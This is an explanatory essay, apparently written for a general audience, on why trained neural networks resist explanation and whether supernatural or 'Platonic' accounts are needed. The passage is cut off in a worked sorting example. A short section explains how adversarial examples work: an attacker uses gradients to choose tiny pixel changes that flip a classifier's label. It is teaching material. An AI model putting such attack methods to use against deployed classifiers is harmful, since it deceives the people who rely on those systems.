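# Can Neural Networks Be Explained Without the Supernatural? Emergence and the Limits of Intuition

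## What a neural network is and what explaining one means

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by repeatedly multiplying, adding and applying a simple cut-off rule. These networks recognise faces in photographs, play Go, translate languages and produce the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Instead of writing the rules for these tasks themselves, programmers write a fairly short program that gradually adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs come close to the ones they want.

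Anyone with a copy of a network can check every multiplication behind an output and still have no idea why the network labelled a picture "cat". Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that the code for an image-recognition network takes fewer than 100 lines, and that students come to understand it in an ordinary course. After training, the same network contains millions of numbers, and neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew felt that they understood how it worked.

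Because of the gap, some people suspect that something beyond the mechanism is at work. Others think the parts and their interactions are enough, but disagree about whether people will ever be able to follow what those parts do. Much of the dispute depends on what a network is and what would count as explaining one, and a very small network can make both fairly clear.

### A network that fits on a page

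Exclusive-or is a rule that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A staircase light with a switch at the top and another at the bottom works this way. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville use the rule as the first worked example in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their 2016 textbook *Deep Learning*.

No set of fixed numbers gives the right outputs if we just multiply each input by its number and add up the results. As the second input goes from 0 to 1, the output has to rise if the first input is 0 and fall if the first input is 1, but a fixed multiplier pushes the output the same way in both cases. The best compromise, measured by squared error, is to output 0.5 for everything.

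The textbook's remedy is an intermediate stage with a cut-off. The cut-off is the ReLU function (short for "rectified linear unit"), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others alone. With inputs x₁ and x₂, the network is:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ReLU(0) = 0 | ReLU(−1) = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
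| 0 | 1 | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | ReLU(2) = 2 | ReLU(1) = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The cut-off matters in only one row. Without it, h₂ would be −1 for the input (0, 0), and the output would be 2.

The fixed numbers in these formulas, such as the −2, are the network's weights. (Practitioners call the −1 inside h₂ a bias, but training adjusts it like the rest, and "weights" commonly covers both.) The values of h₁ and h₂ are activations, which the network computes from each input and which vary with it. Units computed at the same stage form a layer. h₁ and h₂ form a layer called hidden because it lies between input and output. Large networks have many layers, each taking the activations of earlier layers as input.

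### How training finds the weights

Goodfellow and his co-authors simply wrote down the right weights. Nobody can do that for a network that recognises cats, so engineers start with random weights and improve them by gradient descent. They choose a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For each weight, they calculate the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, and move the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

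Suppose that every weight in the exclusive-or network is already right except the last one, which is −1 where it should be −2. The network then outputs 0, 1, 1, 1 for the four inputs. (This is the ordinary "or", which counts "both" as a yes.) Only the input (1, 1) goes wrong, by 1, so the mean squared error is 1/4 = 0.25. Call the faulty weight v. For (1, 1) the output is 2 + v, the loss over all four inputs is (2 + v)²/4, and its slope is (2 + v)/2, which comes to 0.5 at v = −1. With a step size of 0.5, the update is

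new v = −1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −1.25.

The output for (1, 1) drops from 1 to 0.75 and the loss from 0.25 to about 0.14. Each further update closes a quarter of the remaining distance, and after ten updates, counting the first, the weight is about −1.94. *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (2023) gives the general rule as W⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = W⁽ᵗ⁾ − α∇L(W⁽ᵗ⁾), where W holds the adjustable weights, α is the step size and ∇L is the list of slopes. Real training usually changes all the weights at once, and the slope for each depends on the current values of the others, so the path is much harder to predict than in this example.

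A language model is the same general kind of network, applied to text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes what is added. The program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "To be or not to", for example, it gives "be" a high probability. The program picks a token, appends it and runs the network again. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next in the training text, which often runs to trillions of words. Further training on sample conversations and human rankings of answers turns the model into a chatbot. A language model has billions of weights, while the exclusive-or network has a handful, and its layers include a step called attention that mixes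 information between tokens. But each weight is still a number in a formula, like the −2.

### Three questions inside one "why"

Someone who asks why a network does something may want to know what function it computes, what internal steps it uses to compute it, or why training produced those steps. The exclusive-or network is small enough that we can answer all three questions.

The network outputs 1 when its inputs differ and 0 when they match. h₁ is the number of inputs that are 1, and h₂ is 0 unless both inputs are 1. The output equals h₁, except when both inputs are 1. The network then subtracts 2 from h₁, which leaves 0.

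Why training produced those steps is a question with a catch, since in the textbook's case no training did. The authors chose the numbers, and they warn that gradient descent would usually not find such tidy ones. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, let training do the work. They set up 1,000 networks with two hidden units each, gave them random starting weights and trained them on exclusive-or with a refined form of gradient descent. In 296 runs the loss fell below a very strict threshold. The successful networks sorted into six types, with 88, 83, 34, 34, 32 and 25 members. One of the types with 34 members is the textbook recipe, apart from a change of scale and offset (Theiss and colleagues coded the inputs as −1 and +1). The type with 83 members works differently. For inputs of 0 and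 1 it amounts to

output = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

which measures the gap between the inputs and never counts anything.

The third question does have an answer, but of a different kind from the first two. The loss depends only on the outputs, and several sets of internal steps give equally good outputs. Every run used the same four examples and the same update rule, so only the random starting weights determined which type each run reached. This answer is historical, and somewhat unsatisfying because it explains the variety but not why one type turned up 88 times and another 25. Theiss and colleagues do not claim that other training methods could produce only these six types.

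The same experiment shows that answering one of these questions may not answer the others. Both recipes compute exclusive-or, so knowing the function does not reveal the steps. Whether they compute the same function also depends on which inputs one considers. Given the input (0.5, 0.5), which exclusive-or does not cover, the counting network outputs 1 and the gap-measuring network outputs 0. Activations can also change while the function stays the same. For example, adding a third hidden unit with an outgoing weight of zero gives the network a new activation that contributes nothing to any output.

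Cognitive scientists have long made similar distinctions. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed studying any information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that run the algorithm. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to language models. Marr's top level matches the question about the function, and his lower two split the question about steps. Training has no level of its own, but Ku and colleagues include it at the top because engineers know a language model's training goal better than anything else about it. They report a successful prediction that didn't require looking inside the model. In 2024, R. Thomas McCoy, a member of the group, reasoned with colleagues that a network trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common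 piece of text, even on tasks where that ought not to matter. GPT-4, a model from 2023, then counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29.

However, the training goal doesn't fully describe what a network does. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer from a model's training on token prediction that it does nothing else. The exclusive-or networks are a small example, since their loss depends only on their outputs, yet some of them reach the answer by counting and others by comparing.

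Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher then at Harvard, argues the other side in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). She says most of her colleagues study how a finished model works, whereas she wants to know why it works that way. In networks that classify images, for example, some units respond strongly to a single class, such as cats, but performance improved when researchers intervened during training to stop such units from forming. Researchers who ignore how a network developed can therefore mistake a leftover from training for a part the network needs. Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, gave this habit its teasing name.

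### Predicting, simulating, explaining

Someone who has seen the exclusive-or network handle all four inputs can predict its output from memory, without knowing how it works inside. Someone with the weights and a pencil can simulate it and get the right output even for inputs nobody has tried, but they have to carry out every step of the calculation. Both may have missed that h₁ counts how many inputs are 1. An explanation picks out what matters in the steps, so it also covers cases that have not come up. If the −2 became −1, someone who has the explanation would see at once that a count of two would no longer cancel to zero and that the network would compute ordinary "or".

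The difference between simulating a network and explaining it is slight for a network with four inputs but very large for a language model, where simulation takes billions of multiplications per token and doesn't help a person understand the model. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls prediction necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding.

An explanation mostly adds compression. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) describes a good explanation as a compressed set of steps or principles that a human can read. On that view, it is reasonable to expect that any trained network has some description shorter than a list of all its weights and activations, but there is no guarantee that a satisfying one exists.

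Researchers disagree about how far a description of a network can be compressed. Lillicrap and Kording compare noughts and crosses with Go. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 different games, yet a player needs only three rules to never lose. For Go, centuries of instruction books have produced no short set of rules that plays well. They suspect that capable networks resemble Go, because so much of what a network stores is arbitrary fact about the world. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns tend to hold them. These facts don't follow from any principle that could replace them in a shorter description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) (mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to recover a network's procedure from its weights and activations). They hold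 that an explanation should show how a network copes with inputs that were not in its training data. In their view, it can do so only by using regularities, which a shorter description can capture. Both views may well be right about the same network, which could handle grammar by something like rules and balloons by something like a list. Large networks also have a complication that the exclusive-or network lacks. They often represent more properties of the input in a layer than the layer has dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

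### Unexplained, beyond human grasp, unexplainable

"We can't explain it" can mean several things, some much stronger than others. In the weakest sense, a behaviour is unexplained if it has no accepted explanation yet. Aspirin's effect on pain was unexplained in this sense for most of the twentieth century. Bayer sold the drug from 1899, and doctors knew that it eased pain, but it was not until 1971 that John Vane showed that it blocks the body's production of substances called prostaglandins.

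A behaviour is beyond human grasp if it has an explanation that no person could follow. When a bucket of sand is tipped onto the ground, ordinary mechanics can explain why each grain lies exactly where it does, but the explanation would run collision by collision through many millions of grains, and nobody could take it in. Philosophers speak of weak emergence when a large-scale result follows from the parts but only through such step-by-step working. Whether something is beyond human grasp depends on the question as much as on the sand, since a teacher can explain in a few minutes why the heap is shaped like a cone.

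The strongest grade is "unexplainable in principle", which means that no explanation exists for any reasoner. One of the few possible everyday examples is the decay of americium, a radioactive metal found in many household smoke alarms. Physicists can predict how many of its atoms will decay in a year, but on the standard reading of quantum mechanics, there is no reason why one atom decayed this second and its neighbour did not. Some physicists reject that reading, which illustrates how hard it is to establish a case of this grade.

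The weakest grade, "unexplained," does not imply the strongest, "unexplainable." In 1970 aspirin's effect had no accepted explanation, but it already depended on prostaglandins. "Unexplained" describes what people know at a certain date. Showing that something is unexplainable takes a separate argument that covers every account anyone could ever give, such as a proof that no suitable account exists. Lillicrap and Kording distinguished three possibilities for a network trained on a complex task. People might one day understand it, or only minds greater than human ones might. Understanding it might also be impossible, in which case researchers could start looking for a proof.

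The strongest grade, unexplainable in principle, is unusually hard for a neural network to reach, because anyone with the weights and the input can produce a complete record of the arithmetic. If that record counts as an explanation, a reasoner with enough memory and patience could follow every output, and the network's behaviour would at worst be beyond human grasp. Anyone who calls it unexplainable in principle must be asking for more than the record, usually a short account, and must show that none exists.

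A supernatural explanation appeals to a cause outside the network's arithmetic, its training, its inputs and the physics of its hardware. Suppose the exclusive-or network prints 1 instead of 0 for the input (1, 1). A mistyped weight, a wrong input or a stray particle that flipped a bit in the computer's memory would be a natural cause, however long it took to find. The explanation would be supernatural if someone claimed that the weights, input and hardware were all in order and that a spirit changed the answer. A person could check that claim by redoing the sum by hand, which gives 0. Saying that nobody knows why a network did something names no cause, so it isn't a supernatural explanation. Likewise, if nothing explains when the atom in the smoke alarm decays, then nothing supernatural explains it either.

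## Why trained networks defy intuition

The exclusive-or network is easy to follow because it has only two hidden units and its weights were chosen by hand to give each unit an obvious job. A useful network has far more units, and training sets its weights. It also tends to store what it has learned in a form that people find hard to read, even when they can see every number.

### Nobody wrote the procedure

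When a bank's software charges a customer the wrong fee, a programmer can search the code for the line that calculates fees. Somebody wrote that line, probably using names like "balance", and may still be available to explain it. A trained network has no such line. Gradient descent keeps whatever lowers the loss, whether or not a person would have thought of it. The exclusive-or networks that compared their inputs instead of counting them are a mild example of such an unexpected solution.

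Training examples shape a network's weights, so studying them could help explain the network, but large training sets would take people years to go through. In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar (2022) calculates that a thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to read the roughly 245 billion words used to train GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. ImageNet, a standard collection of 14 million labelled pictures, would occupy one person for more than 40 years at 30 seconds a picture. For years, thousands of researchers built models on ImageNet and overlooked the racist and misogynist labels it contained. Companies also often keep their training data private. Sarkar compares explaining a model without its data to explaining a river's course from the motion of the water while ignoring the valley it runs through.

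The comparison works well for explaining why training produced a particular procedure, but less well for explaining what the procedure is. Just as someone can measure the current without having seen the valley, they can examine the weights without having seen the training data.

### Too many numbers to read

Mistral Large 4, a language model from October 2026, reportedly has 1.05 trillion weights. A person reading one weight a second, without sleeping, would need about 33,000 years to read them all. They would also learn very little, because a single weight means nothing without the numbers around it. Even in the exclusive-or network, the −2 makes sense only if you know what h₂ does.

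An explanation therefore has to leave out most of the numbers. Sarkar cites experiments in which too much information overwhelmed people and made an explanation less useful. If people can take in only so much, explanations of larger models have to leave out more, and so they describe the calculation less closely. Sarkar doubts that people can expect a satisfactory explanation for every prediction of a model as complex as a brain.

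However, the number of parts alone is a poor guide to how hard something is to explain. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, yet a short law relates its pressure to its temperature. The difficulty depends on how much detail we can leave out and still get the right answer. For a network, the obvious approach is to ignore the individual weights and describe what each hidden unit, often called a neuron, does. If one neuron responded only to dogs and another only to the colour red, we could describe a network by listing its neurons and their connections. Some neurons in image classifiers do behave like this, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

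### More features than neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". A feature does not need its own neuron. If a layer has two neurons, their activations are two numbers, which we can draw as an arrow on a sheet of paper. A feature can correspond to a direction on that sheet, so that the arrow points that way when the feature is present.

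Two neurons can hold more than two features, which is called superposition, even though only two directions on a sheet of paper can be at right angles to each other. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The result depended on how often the features occurred. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

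*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) writes the network as

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where x lists the features that are present, W turns that list into an arrow, Wᵀ reads the features back from the arrow, and b is a list of offsets. We can work through the pentagon by hand if we give every direction length 1 and set every offset to −0.309. (Training would find its own values.)

Suppose that the features are:

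1. the text is in French
2. it contains a date
3. it mentions horses
4. it contains computer code
5. it sounds angry

To read a feature, we take the dot product of the arrow with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. For two arrows of length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. In a regular pentagon there are only three possibilities:

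- a feature with itself: cos 0° = 1
- neighbours, such as 1 and 2: cos 72° = 0.309
- features that are not neighbours, such as 1 and 3: cos 144° = −0.809

We then subtract 0.309 and apply the ReLU. The table shows the results for a French text with none of the other features and for a French text that mentions horses.

| Feature | Dot product: French only | Readout | Dot product: French and horses | Readout |
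|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. French | 1 | 0.691 | 1 − 0.809 = 0.191 | 0 |
| 2. Date | 0.309 | 0 | 0.309 + 0.309 = 0.618 | 0.309 |
| 3. Horses | −0.809 | 0 | −0.809 + 1 = 0.191 | 0 |
| 4. Code | −0.809 | 0 | −0.809 + 0.309 = −0.5 | 0 |
| 5. Anger | 0.309 | 0 | 0.309 − 0.809 = −0.5 | 0 |

The readout is right when only one feature is present, because the subtraction removes exactly the overlap between neighbours and the ReLU removes the negative numbers. When French and horses are both present, their arrows partly cancel, and their sum points halfway between them, in the direction for dates. The readout then fails to detect either feature and falsely indicates a date.

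An arrangement that makes such mistakes can still lower the loss if the mistakes are rare. If each feature appears independently in 10% of texts, 92% of texts contain at most one of the five, and the pentagon reads all of those correctly. If each appeared in half of all texts, only 19% would contain at most one. The pentagon also reads pairs of neighbours correctly, so only half of the ten possible pairs cause mistakes.

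Looking at the neurons one at a time would not reveal any of this. If the first neuron's activation is the coordinate along the French direction, it is 1 for a French text, 0.309 for a text with a date or an angry text, and −0.809 for a text about horses. Researchers call a neuron that responds to unrelated things polysemantic. Someone who recorded this neuron for a week might well conclude that it was random, even though it was working correctly.

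A layer with n dimensions can have at most n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with n. Two directions picked at random in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.03, compared with 0.309 for neighbours in the pentagon. Each overlap in a large layer is therefore small, but there are a great many of them.

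Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this carried over from toy networks to real ones. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) came to see the connections that arise from overlapping features as a central problem in moving from explaining one output to explaining the model more broadly. Researchers have methods for recovering features from the mixture, and they can also try to prevent the mixing. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) displays neurons from a language model built to be sparse, and these neurons respond to clear and specific concepts. Polysemantic neurons may therefore be a product of the usual designs that other designs can avoid.

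### Small changes that flip an answer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a different answer. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues made image classifiers mislabel photographs by altering the photographs too slightly for a person to notice. A second network, trained on different pictures, also mislabeled some of the altered photographs.

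A crude classifier shows how this can happen. It takes 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. It adds up half of the brightnesses, subtracts the other half, and outputs "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. For random brightnesses, the additions and subtractions would mostly cancel, and the total would typically be about 7,400 away from zero. A picture with a total of +7,400 is labeled "cat". If every added pixel is darkened by one step and every subtracted pixel is brightened by one step, nobody would see the difference, but each of the 10,000 changes lowers the total by 1. The total falls to −2,600, and the label becomes "dog".

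If each pixel went up or down one step at random, the changes would mostly cancel and typically move the total by about 100. A network can therefore give the right answer for a photograph covered in static but the wrong one when a much fainter, deliberately chosen pattern is added instead.

The trick depends on having many pixels. With n pixels, coordinated one-step changes move the total by n, while the typical total is only about 74√n. For 100 pixels, the changes move the total by 100, compared with a typical total of 740, so the answer usually stays the same. For 10,000 pixels, they move it by 10,000, which is more than the typical total of 7,400. We tend to picture spaces with two or three dimensions, where a tiny step in each direction is still a tiny step overall, but with enough dimensions those steps add up to a large change.

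These numbers are only an illustration, because real classifiers have many layers and the pixels of real photographs are not random. But a ReLU network behaves exactly like a weighted sum as long as no unit crosses its cut-off, so similar arithmetic applies to small changes. The attacker can calculate the pattern, because the method that finds the slope of the loss for each weight can also find the slope for each pixel, which shows which way to change that pixel.

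Superposition may make networks more vulnerable to attack. When features overlap, a readout responds slightly to many unrelated features, so an attacker can shift it by changing each of them a little. Elhage and colleagues found what they called preliminary evidence for this link in toy networks.

### Guessing from the outside

Someone who can't interpret a network's internal workings might still learn what to expect from it by using it, as we do with a colleague. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how well this works. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them its answer to a different question and asked whether they wanted to change their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. With most random pairs of questions,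 nobody changed their estimate, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs where people did. They collected 18,972 responses.

People changed their estimates in fairly consistent ways, so the researchers could train a small language model to imitate them. They then used the imitation to test eight larger models. For each question, they gave the score

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not, b is the person's estimated confidence in the model, and α sets how much misplaced trust costs. With α = 1, which suits someone who will use the model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 did best of the eight, with 0.569 after scaling to a maximum of 1. With α = 99, which suits someone who wants to be 99% sure, it did worst, with 0.379. The best score was then 0.392, for Alpaca, a far weaker model.

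That is a narrow gap, and it depends on how well the imitation stands in for real people. But it is easy to see how a better model could do worse. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A person who had passed the harder course could almost certainly do the easier one, so a user who sees the model solve the harder problems will trust it with the easier ones. The survey found real cases of this. Llama-2, a model from 2023, correctly calculated the marginal propensity to consume, an economic quantity, and then got a line of basic arithmetic wrong. Seeing the first answer had made people more confident about the second.

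All eight models are now old, and newer ones no longer make many of these mistakes, but the mismatch remains. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), 23 language models averaged 100% on addition problems but struggled to count the zeros in a large grid, a task most people would find tedious rather than hard. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes models that can correctly define a concept such as metaphor but then fail to recognise examples of it.

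He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, studied choices with no correct answer. They gave 300 people problems such as how much of 100 tokens to give to a stranger or risk on a bet, and paid them to predict accurately what GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Each person's predictions also tended to follow their own choices. Another 300 people, who predicted what other people would choose, projected their own choices about as strongly but were much more accurate. Presumably, using yourself as a model works tolerably well for other people because they resemble you. People who had used AI more did not predict GPT-4o's choices any better.

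Asking a model what it can do is not a reliable way to find out. All the models in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) overestimated how many of 1,140 programming tasks they would solve. A model's activations contain better information. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations fitted to predict something. Before a model had produced a word, the probes could predict whether it was likely to get a mathematics or programming problem right. The difficulty they detected differed systematically from human judgements of difficulty. So at least some of the behaviour that people find hard to predict follows a pattern, which they miss because they expect a different one.

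### A chip with nothing hidden

If intuition fails from the outside, the natural next step is to examine the system's inside with the standard tools of science. But it is hard to know whether those tools work on a system nobody understands. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem by trying the tools of neuroscience on a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely.

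They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip through a microscope and mapped all its connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate and record all 3,510 of its transistors. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

Neuroscientists often study a brain area by looking at what goes wrong when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games still started. They found that 1,565 transistors made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 186 stopped only one game, so a careless researcher could have concluded that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. In fact, each transistor is part of a simple component, such as an adder, that every program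 uses in its own way.

Other methods were misleading too. Neuroscientists also look for cells whose activity varies with something in the outside world. A few transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none had a direct role in setting it. A statistical method for tracing influence between parts found some real connections and missed others. A method for summarising the activity of all the transistors at once picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing, but that tells us little about how the chip computes.

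Jonas and Kording admitted that a chip differs from a brain in many ways, and they recorded only the games starting up. Research on artificial networks has since run into a similar problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found what looked like brain activity related to the people's emotions. The result was a statistical error. The paper describes a similar test on a language model whose weights are random, so it has learned nothing. When the model was given 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations appeared to track whether the review was favourable. A standard statistical correction would remove that result, but the paper lists more sophisticated methods that also produce plausible explanations of random networks. It recommends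 running every method on a random network too, to see whether it finds the same thing there.

Neither experiment is evidence that a network has no explanation. Engineering students learn how the 6502 chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers through an adder or another component. Jonas and Kording did not find that explanation with the standard methods, and they attributed the failure to the methods.

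However, we can't infer from the chip that a trained network has an equally neat explanation. The small team of engineers who designed the 6502 divided it into components they could think about one at a time, but gradient descent doesn't have to divide a network that way.

According to Jonas and Kording, a better idea of what to look for would have helped most with the chip. If they had known that it contained adders, they could have searched for them. Similarly, recordings from the pentagon's two neurons look muddled to someone who expects one feature per neuron, but someone who has thought of superposition can look for five directions and check the angles between them.

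## The view that something beyond the mechanism is at work

Some people conclude that if nobody can fully explain a system, something beyond its mechanism contributes to its behavior. Religious writers have suggested that spirits act through chatbots, and the biologist Michael Levin thinks that patterns from a non-physical realm enter even simple programs. An older philosophical idea, strong emergence, holds that a whole can behave in ways that no one could deduce even from complete knowledge of its parts.

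### Spirits and oracles

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's language model LaMDA was a person. The Washington Post reported that Lemoine, who was also a Christian priest, had reached this conclusion as a priest rather than a scientist. LaMDA's replies had included a claim to have a soul. "Who am I to tell God where he can and can't put souls?" Lemoine wrote. Google rejected his claims and later dismissed him.

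In his 2023 essay *The Universal*, Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist and Orthodox Christian, draws on the occultist Rudolf Steiner, who predicted that a spirit called Ahriman would take bodily form. Kingsnorth raises the possibility that people are now building a body for something like Ahriman out of computers. On this view, the engineers need not intend this or even know about it.

Other believers have no such theory but find the replies convincing. In May 2025 Rolling Stone reported on families who had lost touch with relatives absorbed in conversations with ChatGPT. One woman said her partner had come to believe that the chatbot was teaching him to talk to God, and at times that the chatbot itself was God.

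The best argument for such claims is that religions have always allowed spirits to act through ordinary mechanisms. In the Bible, the apostles cast lots to choose a replacement for Judas, and nobody supposed that the lots had to break the laws of physics. A believer can therefore accept every fact about weights and activations and still hold that something speaks through them. But this argument applies equally well to any other machine, such as a toaster. It gives no reason to single out neural networks, so something else must explain why people single them out.

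Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026), by the anthropologist Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari, proposes that people single out chatbots because they are opaque. Many traditional oracles rely on chance. In the Ram Shalaka, a Hindu method, a questioner puts a finger on a random square of a 15-by-15 grid, and a fixed counting rule then leads to a verse of scripture. Some Christians open the Bible at random for the same purpose. Nobody can say how the random choice connects the question to the answer. According to Keane and Tewari, this gives the answer more authority because the answer seems to come from a disinterested source beyond human limits. They think chatbots gain authority in a similar way, since not even the designers can say how they arrive at an answer.

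If Keane and Tewari are right, people would treat chatbots as oracles whether or not a spirit was involved, so the fact that they do is not evidence of one. It's also unclear how many people treat chatbots this way. According to the article's headline, 1 in 10 Americans are reviving prophecy, but that figure is the share of people in a survey who use chatbots for emotional support or companionship.

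The comparison also has a weakness. The finger lands on its square without regard to the question, so if the verse fits, the only ordinary explanations are luck and the reader's ingenuity. A chatbot computes its answer from the words of the question, after training on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it advice, so we should expect the answer to fit.

Experts also use the language of magic. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) collects examples. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the success of deep learning (training networks with many layers) "a kind of magic", meaning that researchers were only starting to understand why it works so well on images and speech. Ali Rahimi of Google compared the field to alchemy. Noam Shazeer, another Google researcher, credited the success of some network designs to "divine benevolence". None of the three was suggesting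 a supernatural cause.

Campolo and Crawford use "enchanted determinism" for talk that presents deep learning as magical and beyond present science, but also as able to detect the truth about people's identities and emotions. They start from the sociologist Max Weber, who called the modern world disenchanted because people believe that calculation can, in principle, master anything. Deep learning is nothing but calculation, yet people describe it in the terms that Weber thought calculation had driven out. Campolo and Crawford worry that if a system used in a court or a hospital seems both infallible and inexplicable, the people it harms have nobody to argue with, and its makers can avoid responsibility.

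### Levin's Platonic space

Levin's claim is much more detailed, and he offers experiments as evidence. His laboratory at Tufts University studies how groups of cells build bodies. In a recorded talk, *Patterns of Form and Behavior Beyond Emergence*, he describes "xenobots", which form when researchers take cells from an early frog embryo and leave them in a dish. The cells join into a small body that swims. If loose cells are nearby, xenobots push them into piles, and the piles grow into new xenobots. Nobody has edited the cells' genes, and evolution never selected frogs for making good xenobots. Levin therefore asks where the xenobots' form and behaviour come from.

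Levin bases his answer on an example from mathematics. A short formula with complex numbers can generate an endlessly detailed picture called a Halley plot. Neither physical facts nor selection determined its shape. He concludes that patterns have a third source besides physics and evolutionary history, a structured, non-physical "Platonic space" that mathematicians explore. He proposes that this space also contains patterns of behaviour, including kinds of minds, and that these patterns enter the world through physical objects, which he calls "interfaces". *Ingressing Minds* (Levin, 2025) extends the idea to machines, and in the talk Levin says he suspects that language models are drawing in patterns nobody has thought to look for.

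Levin thinks physicalism, the view that everything is physical, fails even without exotic physics. Some cicadas come out of the ground only every 13 or 17 years. One explanation is that these numbers are prime, which makes it harder for predators with shorter cycles to synchronize with them. But why 13 and 17 are prime is a question for mathematics, and no change to the physical world could alter the answer. Levin also dislikes the usual alternative of calling such patterns emergent. He thinks this just means that they surprised us and that we have to wait for the next surprise, while a structured space of patterns would give researchers something to map.

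### A sorting experiment

Living cells may always contain some mechanism that biologists have missed. To rule this out, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, turned to short programs that put numbers in order. In an ordinary sorting program, one procedure moves all the numbers. Zhang and colleagues instead made each number a "cell" that moves itself according to one of three rules:

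- A bubble cell swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that one is smaller.
- An insertion cell swaps with a larger left neighbour, but only once all the cells to its left are in order.
- A selection cell aims for a particular place, at first the leftmost, and swaps with whichever cell is there if that cell is larger. If it is smaller, the selection cell aims one place further right.

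They then gave the cells in one array different rules at random, calling a cell's rule its "algotype". The mixed arrays still sorted themselves. Zhang and colleagues also measured the share of neighbours with the same algotype. In arrays with two algotypes, this share started at about 0.5, rose during sorting, and returned to about 0.5 at the end, because a cell's final place depends only on its number. As a control, they repeated the experiment with two labels for the same rule.

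| Mixture | Peak with different rules | Peak with identical rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The controls also peaked above 0.5, as expected for the maximum of any value that fluctuates around 0.5. That leaves a gap of 0.04 to 0.12 to attribute to the difference between the rules. The gap is small but statistically significant, and it is surprising because no rule refers to algotypes. In his talk, Levin describes the cells as able to "recognize" others with the same algorithm and calls the clustering a side quest.

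However, an example with four cells, small enough to follow by hand, shows that clustering can happen without recognition. The cells start in the order 3B, 4S, 1B, 2S, where B is a bubble cell and S is a selection cell.

| Move | Array afterwards | Neighbouring pairs of the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3B 4S 1B 2S | 0 of 3 |
| 2S aims for the leftmost place and swaps with 3B | 2S 4S 1B 3B | 2 of 3 |
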